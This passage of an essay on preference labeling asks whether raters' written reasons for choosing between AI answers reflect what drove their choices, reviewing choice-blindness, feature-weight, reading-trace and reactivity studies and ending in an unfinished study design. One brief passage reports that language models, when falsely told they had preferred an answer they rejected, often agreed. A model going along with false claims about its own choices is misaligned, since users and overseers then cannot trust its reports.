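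People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the friendly version found them attractive. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters' general opinion of an answer affects their judgment of its accuracy. If so, raters may say they disliked an answer because it was inaccurate when the dislike came first.

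Mention rates can be too high as well as too low. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions included a passage describing the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the extract's emotional impact. Students whose version left the passage out reported the same impact from the extract.

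### What the shoppers could have known

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also concede that participants who named a different cause may have named the more important one. For example, students in one experiment memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. So about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation.

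Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments had used the wrong questions. Some included so much background that people could answer without remembering anything, many were asked too late, and others required a comparison that had never been in anyone's memory. For example, a student who read the extract with the crib passage can't remember how she would have felt without it. They found the results compatible with their own theory of what people can report.

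The stocking experiment fits this reply well. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers' choices, and each shopper made just one. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. A shopper who did this might have thought "this one is at least as good as the others" when she reached the end. She would then have been right to say that she didn't choose the pair for its position. Asking how she went through the pairs might have revealed the habit that led her to the right-hand one.

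Other critics go further. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that their data don't hold up once one allows for participants responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics who cite the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

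These objections support some kinds of rationale more than others. A rater who writes "I noticed that B gives a different time in summer" is reporting a thought she may well remember, but one who writes "the length made no difference to me" is making a causal claim she has no good way to check. Ericsson and Simon also quote an older remark that a report is reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

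### Raters who explained a choice they hadn't made

People sometimes explain a choice they never made, a phenomenon psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites the original experiments by Johansson and colleagues (2005), who asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

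Wu tried the same trick on raters. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After half of their choices, they saw a page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. Raters pointed out the swap on 18 of the 200 occasions, or 9%.

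Wu then had the 200 explanations sorted by which answer they described:

| What the explanation described | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
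| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations of the answer on the page are the most worrying for anyone who relies on rationales. For the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one rater chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information". A coder would record correctness as this rater's criterion, although the rater had rejected that answer a moment earlier. Length and timing would not have identified such explanations either, since Wu found that explanations of unnoticed swaps matched ordinary ones on both.

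But more raters described the answer they had originally chosen, even with the other one in front of them. Excluding reported swaps and vague explanations, 111 explanations could be traced to one of the two answers, and 69 of these (62%) matched the original choice. These raters evidently remembered something. On an ordinary form, which shows either the answer the rater chose or no answer at all, the page would be less likely to interfere with that memory.

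A rater can remember an answer accurately without knowing why she chose it. The rater who wrote about Columbus remembered that her answer gave more details. She may have chosen it for the details, or she may have just noticed them and found them easy to write about afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could also have described their stockings accurately while being wrong about why they chose them.

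The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the rater wrote that the answer wasn't the one she had selected, so criticism of the answer on the page didn't count. Eleven raters reported at least one swap. Another nine reported none but described the swapping in the final questionnaire. Some of the nine may have realized it only then, and others may have noticed earlier but decided it was a software fault or not worth mentioning. Their task was to give a reason, and they had to write something of a minimum length before they could continue.

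The page also made swaps hard to spot. It showed a single answer without its A or B label, so raters could only compare it with their memory. Wu notes that professional rating platforms often keep both answers in view. The raters' preferences may also have been weak. They agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which suggests that many pairs were close, and someone who barely preferred A can easily find something to like about B.

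A similar test on language models gave consistent results. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. The models were more likely to go along with this when their first choice had differed from the human label. Wu treats such choices as weak preferences, but a model can also disagree firmly with a human label.

Language models did most of the coding of the raters' explanations. Two models classified whether each explanation mentioned a swap and agreed every time, which isn't surprising for so simple a task. Four models did the harder task of classifying which answer each explanation described, and Wu reports that a manual check of all their classifications changed three borderline cases. Three more coders then reviewed only the explanations classed as describing the answer on the page, and moved 13 of them to other categories. Nobody reviewed the other categories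 in this way, so any explanations that belonged with the 42 but had been placed elsewhere would have stayed there, and the 21% may be too low.

Each rater also explained six choices that involved no swap, and these 300 explanations could show how often coders trace a genuine reason to the wrong answer. If coders traced 5% of them to the rejected answer, a similar share of the swapped cases could be coding errors. At 20%, the evidence for invented reasons would largely disappear.

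Finally, 50 people is a small sample. Wu gives an interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that raters didn't report, but this treats the 200 trials as independent. Each person did four trials, and 11 people accounted for all 18 reports, so the real interval is wider.

### Comparing what raters mention with what predicts their choices

Researchers can also test rationales without deceiving anyone, by estimating from the labels alone how much each feature influenced raters' choices. The simplest method is a logistic model, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with a few measured features.

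Take an invented project in which every pair has one correct and one wrong answer. The researcher measures how much longer one answer is than the other, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical amount by which the pairs vary, say 100 words). She then finds the weights that make the raters' real choices as probable as possible. Suppose the result is

log-odds of choosing A = 0.8 × (extra length of A) + 0.4 × (correctness)

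where correctness is +1 if A is the correct answer and −1 if B is. The function σ from the first section turns log-odds into a probability. If A is wrong and the answers are equally long, the log-odds are −0.4 and A wins 40% of the time. Extra length soon makes up for the error:

| Extra length of the wrong answer | Log-odds | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 40% |
| 50 words | 0 | 50% |
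| 100 words | 0.4 | 60% |
| 200 words | 1.2 | 77% |

Suppose that 70% of the rationales in this project cite accuracy and 5% cite length. Most raters' stated reasons would then be incomplete rather than wrong. Correctness did affect their choices, since the correct answer wins 60% of the time at equal length, but so did length, which they left out.

Raters may also have given their real reason without saying what it was based on. If a rater takes length as a sign of accuracy, her rationale reports her belief that the response is more accurate, while the model's weight on length reflects the source of that belief. The two would conflict only if she had never thought about accuracy, and the model can't show that she hadn't.

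Mention rates and weights also measure different things, so a researcher can't simply rank the features by each and compare the rankings. A weight describes how much a given difference between two answers matters, while a mention rate also depends on how often the answers differ. If both answers were correct in nine pairs out of ten, few raters would have reason to cite correctness, however much they cared about it. The comparison is fairer if the researcher calculates each mention rate only from pairs in which the answers differ on that feature, and counts only mentions that favor the chosen answer.

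Comparing raters with each other is more informative. Suppose all raters judge the same known-answer pairs, and the two answers in each pair are about equally long. If raters who usually cite accuracy choose the correct answer 75% of the time and the others do so 55% of the time, citing accuracy is some evidence of how a rater chooses. If the figures are 61% and 59%, it is very little evidence. The same test works for length or tone, unless raters mention them as rarely as the raters in HelpSteer2-Preference mentioned an assertive tone.

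### What else the weight on length may include

The weight of 0.8 for length may include some of the influence of other features that the researcher left out. Longer answers tend to be more complete, to have more headings and lists, and perhaps to come from better models.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that 100 extra words really add only 0.2 to the log-odds. Completeness, which the researcher hasn't measured, adds 1.2 for each point on some scale, and answers that are 100 words longer score half a point higher on average. A model without completeness will then give length a weight of about

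0.2 + (1.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The sum is exact for a linear model and approximate for a logistic one. Three-quarters of the apparent effect of length comes from completeness, which is sensible to prefer.

The obvious remedy is to add a measure of completeness to the model. It is better for someone other than the raters to measure it, by counting how many items from a prepared list each answer covers. If the raters score completeness themselves, a long answer may seem more complete to them than it is, and using their scores will then obscure part of the heuristic the model was meant to find.

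Errors in measuring correctness cause a similar problem. If the researcher's answer key is wrong for some pairs, the model will underestimate how much weight raters give to correctness. If longer answers are also more often correct, the model will attribute some of the effect of correctness to length. Adding more pairs won't fix this, because the bias comes from errors in the key rather than from too small a sample.

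A single weight also hides any differences between raters. Estimating a weight for each rater would reveal them, but that requires many labels per person. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether a rater likes length or is misled by it. Finding that out requires an experiment like those in the previous section.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A researcher who measures only length and correctness can't discover that raters were following something else. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each answer into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data using only a few active features at a time, learned 32 recurring differences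 in each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature was strong. Movva and colleagues kept a description only if it also fitted pairs that the model hadn't used to write it. They then estimated how well each feature predicted raters' choices in a logistic model that also included length.

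They applied this to seven datasets and found large effects. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, an answer with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than one without them, after controlling for length. An answer that refused a request won 31 points less often. In the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters are biased against answers that express uncertainty, though an answer that deflects is also less useful.

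One result shows how easily a researcher could misread an inferred weight. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Raters apparently rejected these answers because they were irrelevant. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. For example, a user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues warn that their features may predict choices without causing them.

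The program had no access to the written explanations in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of them and used a language model to check whether each one mentioned any of the four features that were active in that pair. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four inactive features chosen at random. For instance, one rater's explanation that "the list format helps me better read" the plan matched an active feature for lists.

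This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it may seem. The program had learned the features from the answers without the labels, so an active feature is a difference between the answers that may not have influenced the choice. The match shows that raters write about real differences between the answers, but a newcomer or a chatbot explaining someone else's choice could do that too. The language model also had instructions to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a feature counted as a match even if the chosen answer lacked it.

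A stricter test would use the differences between raters. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for individual raters in Community Alignment and found that they disagreed most about lists. The majority preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Researchers could check whether the raters who write that they like paragraphs are the ones whose choices favor them. If so, raters know at least their own formatting preferences. Formatting is an easy case, though, because it is easy to see and not embarrassing to mention.

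This method can't help with accuracy, which is a harder case. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent an answer are unlikely to capture whether it is true. Someone still has to establish which answers are correct before comparing what raters say about accuracy with how much it influenced them.

### Recording what raters read

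A rater can't have compared two claims if she never read one of them. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what 300 people read while they judged 1,000 pairs of answers, with ten pairs per person and three people per pair. All the text was blurred, and participants uncovered it a little at a time by moving the mouse over it. The software logged how long they spent on each word.

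Participants often didn't finish reading the answers, although the instructions told them to read both carefully. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more of the answers they rejected than of those they chose. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide partway through. A rater who stops reading B after two sentences and then writes "A is more accurate" has compared the whole of A with only the opening of B.

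Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. When they reread anything, they usually finished on the answer they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last check before deciding. But participants also knew they would have to give a reason after each choice, so some may have settled on an answer and then gone back to find a reason for it before they clicked.

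Reading records can also help interpret disagreement. People who reread part of the page were more likely to agree with others about which answer was better. Those who went back and forth between the two answers were less likely to agree, and pairs of people who disagreed had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). These differences are small, but they suggest that some disagreements come from uncertainty rather than firm, opposite tastes. An uncertain rater would have less of a reason to report, even if she wrote one down.

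After each choice, participants picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. De Langis and colleagues tested whether people who gave the same reason were more likely to agree on the answer, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They didn't compare the reasons with what people had read, but they have released the data, so other researchers could.

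The comparison would be most useful for stated reasons that depend on reading particular words. In the Singapore example, a rater who ticked "more accurate" but never uncovered "8 pm" or "5 am" can't have compared the two times. If she uncovered both, she may have compared them, or she may have read them and still chosen by tone. A rater can judge which answer is "more concise" with hardly any reading, because the blurred text still shows which is longer. This means a rater could choose by length without leaving any trace in the record.

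The method has other limits. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and some participants in a pilot study complained about this, so raters may skip more than they would on a normal page. The cursor can also rest on a word while the rater thinks about something else. And the software records only what happens on the rating page. It could show that the rater who wrote "I looked it up and A is right" had read the time in A, but not whether she had searched for it in another tab.

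## Whether asking for reasons changes the judgment

De Langis and colleagues' participants had to pick a reason after every choice, and Wu's raters had to write one after half of their choices. Neither study included raters who only chose, so neither can show whether people would have labeled the answers differently if they hadn't been asked for reasons. Psychologists call it reactivity when a request to report on a judgment changes the judgment. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, distinguish positive reactivity, where people do better at the task, from negative reactivity, where they do worse.

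Applying those terms to a preference label requires a standard for doing better. On the Singapore question, a rater does better by choosing B. For two drafts of a condolence letter, the rater's own taste may be the only standard, and a researcher can then show that the labels changed but not that they improved.

### How the request could change a label

A rater who expects to explain her choice may work harder. She reads both answers to the end, notices that one gives the time as 8 pm and the other as 5 am, and looks it up. Checking reduces k, which in the first section's algebra is how much she takes length as a sign of correctness. More raters should then choose B, and the improvement should be greatest for errors that anyone could find by looking.

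If she composes her reason while she reads, she may instead give more weight to features that are easy to put into words, many of which are visible ones such as detail, length and headings. It's easy to write "A explains the time zones" and much harder to say why B's single line sounds like it came from someone who knows the answer. More raters would then choose A. They might also take longer than usual, so extra time on the page doesn't prove that they judged more carefully.

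The rater may instead choose the answer she can most easily defend to whoever reads her reason. If a manager marks down thin explanations, that favors A. If the reader is likely to look up the time, the rater needs to get it right. If so, the labels should change with the audience, even if the question on the form stays the same.

| Effect of the request | The Singapore pair | Two correct answers, one longer |
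|---|---|---|
| Raters check more | More choose B | Little change |
| Raters favor what they can easily describe | More choose A | More choose the longer answer |
| Raters choose what they can defend | Depends on who reads the reasons | Depends on whether the reader values detail or brevity |

All of this can happen in the same rater. Because she has to write something, she might look up the time for one pair and count the headings in the next.

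### Extra effort

Double and Birney describe a meta-analysis that pooled 94 studies of people who spoke while they worked on a task. Just saying their thoughts aloud had no effect on how well they did. When they also had to add something more, such as an explanation of their thinking, they did better. A written reason is an explanation, so this is evidence that asking for reasons could help raters when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

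The average combines some very different results. In one experiment that Double and Birney cite, older adults who thought aloud during a test of visual patterns gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud didn't affect anyone's performance on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters suspected that speaking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence of it.

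Research on framing effects is a closer parallel to asking raters for a brief written reason. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. In the best-known problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain program. When the first program is described instead as one under which 400 people will die, most choose the gamble. The wording is a surface feature, like length or tone, and it seems that a little more thought should remove its influence on the choice.

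LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this by giving 365 Princeton students up to seven problems of this type. About half had to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice" on each problem, while the others only chose. Framing effects appeared on all seven problems. On the disease problem, 28% took the gamble when the description mentioned lives saved and 68% when it mentioned deaths.

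Having to give a reason made no reliable difference to the effect on six of the seven problems. On the seventh, a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the description influenced only the students who gave reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir attach little importance to this exception, because they ran 28 similar tests and one in twenty should reach significance by chance.

Another difference in their results matters more for preference labels. In one problem, students voted for one of two political candidates, Frank or Carl. Of the students who gave reasons, 40% voted for Carl, compared with 56% of those who didn't. LeBoeuf and Shafir were studying framing, so they considered such differences of little theoretical interest. But if a labeling project added a reason box and 16% of its labels moved from one answer to the other, its developers would want to know. The difference is unlikely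 to be due to luck. If asking for reasons had no effect on any of the seven problems, a result this strong would appear in at least one of them only about 3% of the time. So asking for reasons can change what people choose without making them any less susceptible to a surface feature.

### Earlier studies that found a benefit

Psychologists had believed that giving reasons reduces framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir trace this belief to a handful of studies with mixed results, and quote two psychologists who wrote in 1998 that the reduction had "already been demonstrated".

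Miller and Fagley (1991) found a significant framing effect only among people who didn't have to give a rationale. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, the results varied by problem. Two problems produced a framing effect without a rationale, and a third produced one only with a rationale. Several others showed no framing effect in either group, so there was nothing for a rationale to reduce. Takemura ran two experiments, and the effect persisted among people who justified their choices in only one. In that experiment, 54% of them took the risky option when the problem described gains and 81% did so when it described losses.

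Sieck and Yates (1997) also found that written justification reduced the effect on the disease problem. Global Cognition, a website that recommends writing to make decisions, reports that the writers were reliably less biased than the control groups and more confident that they had chosen well. LeBoeuf and Shafir add that the reduction appeared only when people had to contemplate the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, answers to the two descriptions differed by 18 percentage points. The delay may have helped by making people elaborate on the problem, or just by distracting them from the original wording. No labeling project could give raters 50 minutes per pair, so the Princeton students' brief rationales better indicate what adding a text box would do.

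LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that a null result can mean the manipulation failed, because writing a brief rationale may not make people think much harder. So they also gave the students a questionnaire on how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The students who enjoyed it most were as susceptible to framing as the rest.

In a second experiment, 292 students saw both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Of those who enjoyed thinking, 79% chose the same program both times, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording of the first version they saw had swayed both groups equally. The thoughtful students were better at noticing that they were about to contradict themselves. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that people follow a principle of good reasoning when they can see that it applies, and that extra thought helps little when they can't.

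This suggests that asking for reasons might help raters catch more errors when the answers contradict each other. A rater looking for something to write about the two Singapore answers may notice that both can't be right. If both answers instead said 8 pm and one was longer, nothing on the page would alert her to a problem. She could think hard about why she prefers the longer answer, and explain it well, without finding a reason to doubt her preference.

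Explaining a choice may draw on the same first impression that caused the mistake. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) had people list their arguments about a version of the disease problem. People who read about gains listed more arguments for the certain option than people who read about losses, and listed them earlier. Statistically, these differences accounted for the framing effect. A rater who initially prefers A may similarly think of A's merits first. Asking her to write them down would then give her more reasons for the choice she was already inclined to make.

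### Features that are easy to put into words

In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated strawberry jams. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the procedure. The students tasted five jams that trained experts had placed at different levels of quality. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote about the jams.

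Wilson and Schooler argue that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that aren't the best ones, and that people then base their choices on those criteria. For example, a student may be able to describe how chunky a jam is but not what makes it delicious. After writing about the chunks, she gives them more weight than she did while tasting.

The MIT Press Reader's article suggests other explanations. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps only because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on blurred memories and the features easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five people are too few to settle the matter.

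If the wish to look consistent was responsible, raters who write their reasons before they choose would give reasons that match their labels almost perfectly. A researcher might then conclude that raters know why they choose, when in fact the form produced the match.

In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler studied how 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Evaluating every attribute also made the courses seem more alike. A form that makes raters score each answer on several scales before they choose, as Nvidia's did, could have a similar effect. Raters who have just found something good in both answers might mark "slightly better" where they would otherwise have marked "much better".

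It's debatable whether moving away from the experts counts as harm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that changing an attitude isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude may be better informed and less impulsive. They argue that the change can still have bad consequences, because people left to themselves often form preferences that suit them well. The same question arises with labels about style. If raters who write reasons prefer more heavily structured answers than they would as ordinary users, a model trained on their labels will learn to add more structure than ordinary users want.

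### Judging how well two stories match

*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) reports two experiments in which the researchers built the right answer into the material, so the judgments were not a matter of taste. Participants read two short stories and rated from 1 to 5 how soundly they matched. In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk offers him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

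Some participants compared the original story with one about a country that survives a neighbor's badly aimed missiles, offers to sell the neighbor computers, and receives a promise of peace. This is a good analogy because the plot is the same, although the characters are completely different. Others compared the original with a story in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, but he shoots it with a bolt that carries the eagle's own feathers. That story has matching characters but a different plot. People normally give more weight to plot than to characters when they judge such matches.

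In the second experiment, which had 128 participants, one group wrote down the reasons for the rating they were about to give. A second group wrote out the first story from memory, a third did a crossword, and a fourth gave their ratings immediately. Their average ratings were as follows:

| Before rating, participants | Same plot, different characters | Similar characters, different plot | Gap |
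|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Did a crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Wrote out the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrote reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Writing reasons raised participants' ratings of the superficial matches and didn't change their ratings of the good analogies, so they distinguished less well between the two. In their reasons for each pair of stories, they made an average of 2.3 comparisons between single events, such as an attack in both stories, but only about 0.5 between whole plots. They left 81% of the plot comparisons vague, with phrases like "the themes were the same", and a third of their claims that the plots matched were wrong. Sieck and colleagues propose that writing about a feature keeps it active in memory, so it counts for more in the rating that follows. Asking for reasons should therefore improve judgments when the features that matter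 are easy to describe, and worsen them when they aren't.

The evidence for harm isn't strong, and Sieck and colleagues call the effect small. In the first experiment, with 72 participants, the effect was in the direction of harm but wasn't statistically significant. In the second, people who wrote reasons gave less weight to plot than the control groups did (p = 0.03), but the test was one-sided, meaning it counted only changes in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06. Combining both experiments, Sieck and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that writing reasons makes people worse at telling plot from surface. Writing reasons clearly didn't help, though most people would have expected it to.

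Writing reasons raised the ratings of matches in general, and writing out the first story did too, though less clearly. This general rise is less worrying for preference labels because it would affect both answers in a pair and cancel out when the rater compares them, but the change in what counts as a good match would still affect the comparison.

A rater judging a long answer is like someone judging the stories. She can easily write that it has five steps and gives examples. It's harder to describe how the steps fit together, or why the fourth doesn't follow from the third. If Sieck and colleagues are right, writing about the steps and examples would increase their influence on her choice. A rater who knows the time wouldn't have this difficulty with the Singapore pair, because "the time should be 5 am" is easy to write.

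McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the effect of explicit reasoning depends on the type of task. Reasoning explicitly made participants' judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one, which fits both the benefits in the meta-analysis and the harm in the jam experiment. The finding is harder to apply to preference labels, since a rater judging one pair may have to do both an analytic task (is the time right?) and an intuitive one (which answer would a traveler rather read?) and then give a single verdict.

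### Who will read the reason

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Asking a rater to write down her reasons makes her accountable if she thinks someone might read them, even if nobody does.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials, much as a labeling project might ask for reasons on a random tenth of its labels. The researchers thought this could push people away from comparing a case with ones they remembered and towards weighing its features by a rule. That should have made them less accurate on a task where memory works better and more accurate on a task where a rule does. On both tasks, having to justify judgments changed neither accuracy nor strategy.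 It only made people less confident, and only on the trials where they had to justify themselves.

That is mostly reassuring about asking for reasons on randomly chosen labels, but if raters feel less sure when they have to explain, they may mark "slightly better" more often on those labels. The labels with reasons would then look like closer calls than the rest. Recording the strength of the preference before the request for reasons appears would avoid most of this.

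But people who wrote down their reasons in Sieck and Yates's experiments became more confident. Sieck and colleagues cite many other studies in which explaining why something might be true made people more certain that it was. The difference may lie in what people had to explain. Describing how you reached a judgment can show you how little evidence you had. Arguing for a conclusion tends to bring to mind points in its favor, and the participants who compared stories wrote down more than six times as many similarities as differences. If that explanation is right, asking raters "How did you decide?" would make them more hesitant, and asking "Why is A better?" would make them surer of A. That prediction needs a direct test, since the experiments also differed in many other ways.

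A rater under pressure from an audience can keep her label and write a more impressive reason for it, as some raters may have done for the auditors of Community Alignment. This is easier than reconsidering the choice, and it lets her stick with the answer she prefers. So an audience may distort the reasons considerably while leaving most labels unchanged. The exceptions would be close calls, where she wouldn't much mind switching.

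### The wording of the question

In an experiment by Double and Birney, people did better on a test of visual patterns when they had to say after each item how confident they were. In a second experiment, with older adults, confidence ratings improved the scores of people who believed they were good at reasoning and lowered the scores of people who didn't. Later work suggested that the word "confident" was responsible. The effect appeared even when people rated something irrelevant, such as their confidence that two squares were the same color. It disappeared when the irrelevant question didn't use that word, and it weakened when "likely" replaced "confident".

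Other researchers have found that asking people to rate their confidence had no effect on how well they answered general knowledge questions, and some have found that people did worse when asked. Double and Birney suggest that a question makes people attend to whatever it brings to mind, which in those experiments was their opinion of their own ability.

The wording of a request for reasons on a preference form affects whether a rater focuses on checking the answers or on the merits of the one she prefers. The list of errors in Hosking and colleagues' study may have directed raters' attention in this way, although it barely changed their average scores. A request for reasons could therefore change what raters pay attention to without changing the share of labels that go to each answer.

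### Reflecting on your own label, and reading someone else's reason

The experiments on jams, courses and stories had control groups, but their tasks were very different from judging a language model's answers. Arzberger and colleagues studied fairness judgments in a setting much closer to that, and interviewed five of the 30 participants afterwards. They report that having participants reflect on their identity and how it affected their judgments led them to deliberate more slowly, consider other perspectives and recognize the limits of what they knew, and nudged some of them to change their views.

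This is useful evidence of what raters can do when a form encourages them to reflect, but it doesn't show how much a reason box changes labels. All 30 people did the exercise, so there was no comparison group. They had also thought about their identities before seeing the first text, which could have changed their judgments even without written explanations. Reconsidering whether a text is fair means weighing values, which is different from correcting a mistake about the time in Singapore. Arzberger and colleagues also note an emotional burden, because people had to disclose personal matters to answer some of the questions.

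In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied how reading reasons, rather than writing them, affects people's judgments. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found the answers to everyday questions. Each answer came with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then compared these ratings with earlier ones given without arguments. On a five-point scale, an argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on another. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by a little under half a point on both sets. An argument for a correct answer lowered its rating slightly, and the researchers suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt.

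These changes are large, but we can't infer from them what happens when a rater writes her own reason. The arguments gave people points they might never have thought of, while a rater explaining her own choice starts from what she has already noticed. The result does matter for labeling projects where raters read reasons they didn't write. If a second rater sees the first one's reason before judging the same pair, the two labels aren't independent. A rater who has a chatbot draft her reason before she chooses is also reading an argument, and it can influence her choice in the way Palta and colleagues found.

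### Which tasks a request is likely to help or harm

Asking for reasons should help most when a rater can check something but otherwise wouldn't bother. Sums, short programs and summaries that come with their source text all qualify, because the rater has what she needs in front of her and can state the result in a few words. It will help more if the two answers disagree, since the disagreement shows her where to look. It may also help somewhat when the answers are long and contain many separate points. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite evidence that people who have to justify a decision use more of the available information when there is a lot of it to combine.

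Asking for reasons will have limited benefit if the rater can't check the answers. A rater who knows no medicine and has no time to search can't establish which of two drug doses is right, however carefully she explains herself. She is more likely to write a better defense of the answer that already looked more professional. Asking for reasons would also have prompted little extra checking from Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators, because they were already testing the programs.

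Asking for reasons is most likely to harm judgments of qualities that people recognize more easily than they describe, such as whether a joke is funny, a translation sounds natural or a reply to someone in distress is kind. A rater who has to justify her choice may favor a reply that offers four suggestions over one that only listens, because the suggestions are easier to point to. The same could happen with long arguments, where a rater can count the points more easily than she can say whether they form a coherent argument. This is an extrapolation from experiments on jams, courses and stories, and the harm in the story experiments was small.

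Asking for reasons will probably make little difference for many ordinary pairs. If one answer refuses to help and the other does what the user asked, almost everyone will choose the second, whether or not they have to explain why. But the vote for Frank and Carl is a reason not to assume that the effect is always zero. The students wrote only brief rationales, and nothing in the problem suggested that their votes would shift by 16 points.

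A project that mixes these tasks could miss the effect. Suppose half of its pairs depend on a fact and half on tone, and experts have judged all of them. When raters aren't asked for reasons, they agree with the experts on 60% of the factual pairs and 70% of the tone pairs. When asked, they check more facts but start counting suggestions, so agreement rises to 70% on the factual pairs and falls to 60% on the tone pairs. Overall agreement is 65% both times, although asking for reasons has made the labels better for training a model to be accurate and worse for training it to be kind.

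## How to run the study and read its results

A study can separate these opposite effects by analyzing factual pairs on their own. To show that the request for reasons caused them, it also has to assign raters to different forms at random. With enough raters, the groups will start out much alike, so a large difference in their labels must come from the forms.

### Four groups, one set of pairs

The study mainly needs known-answer pairs, in which the researcher already knows which answer is correct. Time-zone questions, short sums and questions about a supplied passage all work. Two people should check the answer key independently, because an error in it would cause raters' correct labels to be marked wrong. A pilot can identify pairs to remove because almost everyone gets them right, since no form could improve those labels much.

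All four groups judge the same pairs:

| Group | What raters do on each pair |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Choose an answer and move on |
| Label, then reason | Choose an answer, which the software locks, then write a reason |
| Reason, then label | Write a reason, then choose |
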